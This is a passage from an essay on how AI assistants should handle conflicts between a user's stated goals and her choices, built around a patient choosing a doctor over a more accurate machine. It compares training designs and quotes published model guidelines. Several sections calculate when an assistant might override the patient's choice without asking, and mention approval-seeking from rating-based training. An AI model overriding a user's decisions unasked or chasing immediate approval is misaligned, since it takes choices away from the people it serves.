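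None of these studies collected a statement, a choice, an immediate rating and a later judgement from the same people about the same decision. A decisive comparison would need to do this and also check the result in a way that doesn't depend on any of the four.

Household energy tariffs would be a suitable subject, because the bills show which tariff was cheapest and a mistake does little harm. The researchers could proceed as follows:

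1. Each participant says what she wants from a tariff, and how much extra she would pay for a simple contract or a familiar company. She also guesses which tariff would suit her best, and says whether she would like advice or would rather have someone decide for her.
2. She chooses between two recommendations, one that supports her guess and one that challenges it.
3. She rates the recommendation straight away.
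4. Six months later, she says whether she would choose the same way again.

The study should assign some conditions at random. Half the participants would be randomly assigned a recommendation instead of choosing one, to test whether living with a tariff changes what people want. Half would see what the other tariffs would have cost them before the follow-up question, and half only afterwards. A small group would skip the first step of stating an aim, since doing so may affect the choice. Everyone would answer a few questions twice, so the researchers could tell a changed preference from an unstable answer.

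Suppose people at first give higher ratings to recommendations that support their guesses. If these recommendations lose their lead only among people who have seen the cost comparison, those people had probably mistaken agreement for accuracy. If the recommendations keep their lead after people see the comparison, people may value the support, or they may care less about cost than they said. The amounts they named at the start would help distinguish these explanations. If a participant asked for someone to decide for her, got that, and still approved after seeing what it cost, her approval would be good evidence that she really wanted to defer.

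The researchers should not treat any one record as the standard for the others. They could test how well each record predicts the other three and, for people who mainly wanted to save money, check the records against their bills. Bills can't provide that check for someone who wanted a company she trusts, and how much her later regret should count remains partly a matter of principle.

The study would need about 190 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting a three-point difference between two records from the same person, judging by how much results varied between people in the lottery experiment. Comparisons between the random groups would take several times as many. In the kidney study, only a third of those who passed the attention checks completed three sessions. At that rate, the study would have to start with nearly 600 people even to compare two records from the same person.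 The researchers would also have to find out why people dropped out, because those who regretted following the advice may be the least willing to come back and say so.

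## What to do in training and in conversation when the conflict is unresolved

Nobody has run a study like that, but patients are already asking assistants for medical advice, so developers have to decide now what an assistant should do when a patient says she wants accuracy but refuses the more accurate machine.

Two patients both want an accurate diagnosis, and both choose a doctor who is right 80% of the time over a machine that is right 90% of the time at their clinic. The first patient cares only about accuracy but thinks the machine is right just 70% of the time. Moving her to the machine would gain her 0.10, or ten percentage points of accuracy. The second patient believes the 90% figure but would give up 15 points of accuracy to see a human. She values the doctor as much as a machine that is right 95% of the time, so moving her would leave her 0.05 worse off.

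Each of the four views implies a design for the assistant. The table shows what the patients would gain or lose by following the assistant's recommendation.

| Design | Recommendation | Distrustful patient | Patient who values human care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow choices | Doctor for both | 0 | 0 |
| Treat every refusal as a mistake | Machine for both | +0.10 | −0.05 |
| Follow the choices that patients endorse | Doctor for both | 0 | 0 |
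| Infer the value of human care from the refusal | Doctor for both | 0 | 0 |
| Measure each patient's belief as well | Machine for the first, doctor for the second | +0.10 | 0 |

Asking the distrustful patient whether she endorses her choice doesn't help her, because she thinks the machine is usually worse and so will say yes. The fourth design also fails her, because it treats her distrust of the machine as a strong wish to see a human.

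The last design fits most of the views. People who want to correct the patient's mistakes or learn how much she values human care need to know what she believes. A defender of choice can also accept the design if the assistant shows the first patient the evidence and she then chooses again. Much of the disagreement is about what to assume when nobody has asked.

### Collecting more than the choice

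Developers could separately record what the rater wants, how often she expects each option to be right in her case, and which option she chooses. This takes longer than a single click, and the extra questions can change her choice. In the experiment on the control premium, participants seemed less willing to pay for control after they had estimated their chances. To check for this, developers could ask a random half of the raters for their estimates only after they have chosen, and compare the two groups' choices.

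They could then repeat the comparison after checking how well the means works. If a machine is right roughly 90% of the time, they would need about 380 diagnoses with confirmed results to measure its accuracy to within about three percentage points. A small clinic could take years to collect that many for one illness. Pooling results from several clinics is quicker but hides local faults. Many questions people ask chatbots have no confirmed answer.

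Finally, developers could show each rater where her choice conflicts with her stated end and let her revise either one, as in the experiment proposed earlier for people who rate medical answers. They should also keep her original answer, because it better predicts what patients will do without advice and because developers need it to measure how much the review changed.

The form also has to make clear whose choice raters should report. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that annotators often change their answers when they think the answers will train a system. Some override their own judgement to teach the system a norm. A rater might choose the doctor for herself and still mark the machine as the better recommendation for other people.

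### Fitting people's answers to the model

Developers usually assume a formula for how people turn what they want into choices, and when the formula is wrong they look for a better one. In their experiments, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues instead kept the formula and tried to get people to answer the way it assumes.

Participants compared short clips of a vehicle in a delivery game. Each move cost 1 point, a coin earned 1 point and the destination earned 50. The researchers taught everyone these values first, so they knew what each participant was supposed to want. They mainly tested two formulas. Both use the logistic curve, but they judge a clip by different figures:

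partial return = points scored during the clip

regret = points lost through poor decisions in the clip, compared with the best possible play

Suppose one clip shows a vehicle making three moves straight towards its destination, and another shows it making three moves directly away and picking up a coin. The first clip scores −3 and the second −2, so the second has the higher partial return. But the second clip leaves the vehicle six moves further from the destination than the first, so it will lose six more points getting there, against the one point it gained. The second clip therefore has a regret of 5, compared with 0 for the first.

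Standard reward learning assumes partial return, meaning that people judge a clip only by the reward within it. Marklund and colleagues showed that if people in fact look ahead, this assumption can lead a system to mistake means for ends. A question that got raters to judge only what happens within the clip could therefore prevent that mistake.

| What the researchers changed | People per group | Moved answers towards partial return? | Moved answers towards regret? |
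|---|---|---|---|
| Showed each clip's figure on the screen | 39 to 43 | Yes | Yes |
| Taught people to work out the figure | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Taught them in one game and tested them in another | 10 | Yes | No |
| Changed only the question | 9 | Yes, slightly | No clear effect |

The neutral question was "Which path do you prefer?" The researchers tried to encourage partial return by asking which path had better immediate outcomes, and regret by asking which path reflected better decision-making. In another version of the game, tunnels sent the vehicle to random places. There they asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" because they wanted people to consider both the points in the clip and where the vehicle ended up. The answers didn't clearly move towards that combination, but they did move towards regret, which the researchers hadn't intended. With nine or ten people per group,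 the smaller effects are uncertain.

In eight of ten comparisons, the altered answers also produced better learned rewards, judged by how often a system trained on those rewards drove nearly as well as possible. But a good fit between people and model doesn't guarantee good data. In one important exception, the group that learned to calculate partial return gave answers that fitted the formula much better than the control group's, but the rewards learned from them were worse. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the formula, which can leave the reward undetermined even when people follow it.

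This could improve the data, or it could push people to conform to the model. The researchers say they change only how people express their reward function, not the function itself. That is plausible in a game where the experimenter sets the goal, but for the same reason, the experiment gives little evidence about people who bring their own goals, such as patients.

Suppose a developer asks the second patient which provider is more likely to be right, and she truthfully answers that the machine is. The question hasn't changed what she wants, but if the developer stores her answer as a preference for the machine, the assistant will send her to an option that is five points worse by her own standards. The developer can avoid this by storing the question with the answer, and by asking separately which provider she would rather see if both were equally accurate.

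Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues similarly suggest that future work could collect answers based on both partial return and regret. Answers based on partial return can teach a system that winning a lottery is better than losing, while answers based on regret can teach it that buying the ticket was a poor decision. Both kinds together would give the system more information than either alone.

Putting figures on the screen seems riskier than rewording a question. Participants followed the displayed figures even though the researchers never told them to. A screen that shows only each provider's accuracy might influence patients in the same way, and nobody has a comparable figure to display for human care.

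### Training on the answers

The reward model could take each patient's trust in the machine as an input, with trust set to the level the evidence supports when the assistant makes a recommendation. On the scale used earlier, where a ten-point lead in accuracy is worth 2 points of score, the machine scores 2 below the doctor for the distrustful patient (t = 0.5) and 1 below for the patient who values human care (t = 1). A straight line fitted through these two cases predicts that the first patient would still prefer the doctor by 1 point once she trusted the machine, when in fact she would prefer the machine by 2.

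The error arises because trust and the value of human care are correlated in these data. Anyone who trusts the machine, reasons correctly and still refuses it must want something besides accuracy. Repeating the comparisons after verification would correct the error, since the first patient's gap would move from −2 to +2 and the second patient's would stay at −1. The method therefore depends on the most expensive data, and also on setting trust to match the machine's actual accuracy. At a clinic with old scanners, where the machine is right only 70% of the time, a developer who assumes full trust would put the machine 2 points ahead for a patient who wants accuracy, when the doctor should be 2 points ahead.

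Another option is to give the model no training signal on contested pairs. Developers can easily get this wrong by deleting only the choices that conflict with people's stated end. In the earlier example, 75 of the 100 patients chose the doctor and 25 chose the machine. Suppose all 100 say they want accuracy. Deleting only the choices that conflict with that end removes all 75 choices of the doctor, so the remaining data favour the machine unanimously. To stay neutral, the developers have to delete the comparison for all 100 patients. Recording it as a tie isn't neutral either, because equal scores predict an even split, and these patients split three to one.

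Even after deleting the pair, the developers need to tell the assistant to ask patients about the conflict when it comes up, because the reward model will still score both options based on similar cases. The drawback of deleting the pair is that the reward model learns nothing from patients about the decision they found hard.

A third design keeps separate scores for ends and means. One model estimates how often each provider is right, and another estimates h, which is how much accuracy this patient would give up to see a person.

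If the machine's accuracy at the clinic drops from 90% to 70%, the developers can change one number, and the advice to the first patient will switch to favoring the doctor. They don't need new preference data. They can also check the accuracy estimate against confirmed diagnoses, which makes errors easier to find than in a single score.

But this design needs two sets of labels, and the two scores aren't always easy to separate. A patient may want a doctor to examine her partly because she thinks he will notice more, and a careless design would count that twice. Someone also has to choose h for a patient who hasn't stated it. Using the two patients' average of 0.075 makes the doctor worth 87.5% and sends both of them to the machine, which is the right advice for only one of them.

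I think separate scores are the best of these designs, mainly because they let the developers leave h blank. The assistant can then ask.

### What asking is worth

Suppose an assistant books appointments, and a patient has chosen the doctor. She is equally likely to be the distrustful patient or the one who values human care. If the assistant leaves her choice alone, she gains nothing. If it switches her to the machine without asking, the average gain is

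0.5 × 0.10 − 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025

If it asks first and switches only the distrustful patient, the average gain is

0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.05

Asking is better as long as the time and annoyance bother her less than losing two and a half points of accuracy (0.025) would. That much accuracy easily justifies a minute of conversation for a possible cancer, but it may not for a mild rash.

A hospital that counted only correct diagnoses would switch everyone, because among 1,000 such patients that produces 100 more correct diagnoses, while asking first produces only 50. But the 500 patients who value human care would lose it, and that loss is worth 75 correct diagnoses to them. By the patients' own standards, the net gain from switching everyone is therefore only 25.

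The calculation so far ignores how a patient might react when the assistant overrules her. She may resent it even if the machine is better for her, or stop trusting the assistant. If c is the harm from overriding her unasked, switching without asking has a net benefit of 0.025 − c, so it is better to leave her choice alone whenever c is above 0.025. This is a low threshold. In the lottery experiment on choosing for oneself, people on average would pay 5% of a lottery's expected value to pick it themselves. Five per cent of the doctor's 80% accuracy is four percentage points, or 0.04. The comparison is loose, and some patients may be glad to have the assistant decide.

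The threshold rises as the assistant's evidence of distrust gets stronger:

| Chance that she merely distrusts the machine | Switch unasked, before the cost of overriding | Ask first |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | −0.02 | 0.02 |
| 50% | 0.025 | 0.05 |
| 80% | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| 100% | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Where the number in the middle column is positive, switching her without asking is exactly as good as leaving her alone if the penalty for overriding her equals that number. At 20%, switching her without asking is worse than leaving her alone even if there is no penalty for overriding her.

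These figures treat it as certain that the machine is right 90% of the time. Suppose instead there is a 90% chance that it works as described and a 10% chance that it is right only half the time. Its expected accuracy is then 86%. Switching gains the distrustful patient 0.06 and loses the other patient 0.09. At even odds between the two patients, switching unasked loses 0.015 on average, while asking first still gains 0.03. Switching unasked would help on average only if the description were more than about 94% likely to be true.

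Patients' answers can also be wrong. If they identify the right explanation 80% of the time, asking is worth 0.035 instead of 0.05. If they do so less than two-thirds of the time, asking is worth less than switching everyone, before counting any harm from overriding patients. The wording of the question therefore matters. People are often poor at explaining their own choices, so "Why do you want the doctor?" is probably a weak question. It may be better to ask a patient whether she would still want the doctor if her clinic's records showed that the machine was right 90% of the time.

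The calculation assumes that the assistant can switch the distrustful patient once it knows why she refused. If she has the final say, she gains only if she accepts the evidence. In the French carbon tax survey, only 12% of those who expected to lose changed their minds when researchers told them they would probably gain. At that rate, asking and then explaining has an average benefit of 0.05 × 0.12 = 0.006, well below the 0.025 from switching her without asking. If overriding her did no harm in itself, switching her without asking would have the better average result whenever fewer than half of distrustful patients accepted the evidence. Anyone who objects has to put the harm of overriding her above 0.019 or hold that she has a right to decide regardless of the calculation.

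### What companies tell their models

OpenAI and Anthropic each publish a document about how they want their models to behave, and both side with the patient's right to decide.

OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgement in situations that instructions don't cover. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI describes the foundation of its approach as "understanding and helping people pursue what matters to them". The company treats instructions as usually the clearest signal of what matters to people.

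*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the new text, quotes the passage closest to the patient's problem. OpenAI writes that a model fails people if it follows instructions only literally or aims for immediate approval, but also that it replaces their judgement with its own if it "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". OpenAI wants GPT to consider how a user might respond to relevant information, overlooked consequences or a chance to think, and to raise such points when appropriate. GPT should not treat its prediction of her decision as a decision she has already made. One of OpenAI's examples is a user who might regret sending an angry email, much like the Claude users who regretted sending messages Claude had drafted.

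For the patient, this means the assistant can mention the machine's record and ask what matters to her, but should book the doctor if she still wants him. Even if the assistant is certain that she prefers the doctor only because she distrusts the machine, it shouldn't switch her to the machine unless she asks. This amounts to setting the penalty for overriding her at more than 0.10 in the calculation above.

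When ends and means conflict, an assistant that treats instructions as the clearest signal could act differently depending on how the same patient words her request. It would book the doctor if she named a means ("Book me a doctor") and the machine if she named an end ("Get me the most accurate diagnosis you can"). Other parts of the Spec reduce this problem. Newsroom America reports a new subsection on how past conversations and memories should inform the model's view of what people want, and Mowshowitz adds that GPT should use such context without overgeneralising from it or overriding the details of a request. He also reports that GPT should check when it expects that someone might not endorse her request on reflection. An assistant that remembers the patient choosing doctors would then have a reason to check before booking the machine.

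Mowshowitz mainly complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach the model or the reader what to do in difficult cases. The patient's case is difficult. The passages he quotes support asking her, but they don't specify how strong the evidence for the machine must be, or how often an assistant may raise the subject again after she says no.

*Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic wants from Claude, and Anthropic uses it in training. Anthropic calls it the final authority and says that all other training and instructions should be consistent with it. The company wants Claude to consider both a user's immediate request and the goals behind it, and to respect her right to make decisions about her own life. Anthropic accepts that people will rely on Claude, and judges that reliance by whether they would endorse it on reflection.

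Under that test, a patient can leave the choice of provider to Claude if, on reflection, she would be glad to. If she wants to get better at judging medical advice herself, Claude should help her do that. People can sincerely endorse bad advice without knowing it is bad, so Claude also has to give her the information that could change her mind.

Mowshowitz sees the Spec as a set of principles and rules of action, and the constitution as more concerned with character and virtue. That difference may matter in situations that neither company foresaw, but both documents would probably lead to much the same conversation with this patient.

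These documents state what the companies are aiming for and are not evidence of how their models behave. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. Training on thumbs-up ratings can also weaken the behavior a company's document describes, because the ratings reward immediate approval.

### Standards for the role instead of preferences

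*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) questions whether preferences should be the target of alignment. It argues that preferences leave out much of what people's values mean to them, and that a single utility scale ignores the possibility that some values can't be measured against each other. If accuracy and human care can't be measured against each other for a patient, she has no h, and the calculations above don't apply to her.

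"Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment" proposes aligning each AI system with standards that suit its social role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant, and having everyone with a stake in the system negotiate those standards. An assistant that helps a patient choose a provider might have to tell her how accurate each provider is, where that figure comes from, and who pays for the assistant. If her choice seems to conflict with what she said she wanted, the assistant might have to ask her about it once. It would then book whatever she chooses. Doctors already work under a similar rule. They explain the options and need the patient's consent, whatever they think of her reasons.

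This approach is attractive mainly because the assistant can act properly without working out which explanation of her choice is correct. All four patients described at the start would get the same information and keep the same right to decide.

The difficulty then arises in negotiating how the assistant should behave. The machine's makers would like it to press harder for the machine, and some doctors would like it to say less. If the parties settle this by voting or bargaining, they still have to combine conflicting preferences, which are now about the rules. The right standard may also depend on whom the assistant works for. A hospital that is short of doctors might reasonably offer the machine first and a doctor on request, but that would be a strange policy for a patient's personal assistant. The patient therefore needs to know whether the assistant works for her or for the hospital.

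Still, patients can read a written standard and object to it, which they can't easily do with a reward model's scores. Smart and colleagues worry that replacing human raters with AI models may close off ways for people to contest the values in these systems. A negotiated standard would keep one way open, as long as patients help write it.

Critics may object that even asking is paternalistic, because an adult patient who has chosen a doctor shouldn't have to defend that choice to a piece of software. The objection is strongest if the assistant questions only people who refuse the machine, because the question then pushes them towards it.

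Defenders can reply that paternalism means interfering with someone's choice for her own good, whereas asking her a question and giving accurate information leaves the choice to her. An assistant that doesn't ask isn't neutral either, since it still has to list one provider first. The reply is convincing only if the assistant treats both choices alike and also asks patients who pick the machine whether they would rather see a person. It must also accept the patient's answer and ask again only if something relevant changes, such as the evidence or the seriousness of the illness, because asking until she gives in would overrule her.

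The charge of paternalism is harder to answer when the correction happens in training. If an assistant books the machine against a patient's wishes, she will find out when she arrives. But if developers train the assistant on scores that assume full trust in the machine, it may list the machine first and describe it more favourably, and she may never learn that someone decided to disregard her distrust. Developers could at least tell her how much trust the recommendation assumes and let her change that assumption.
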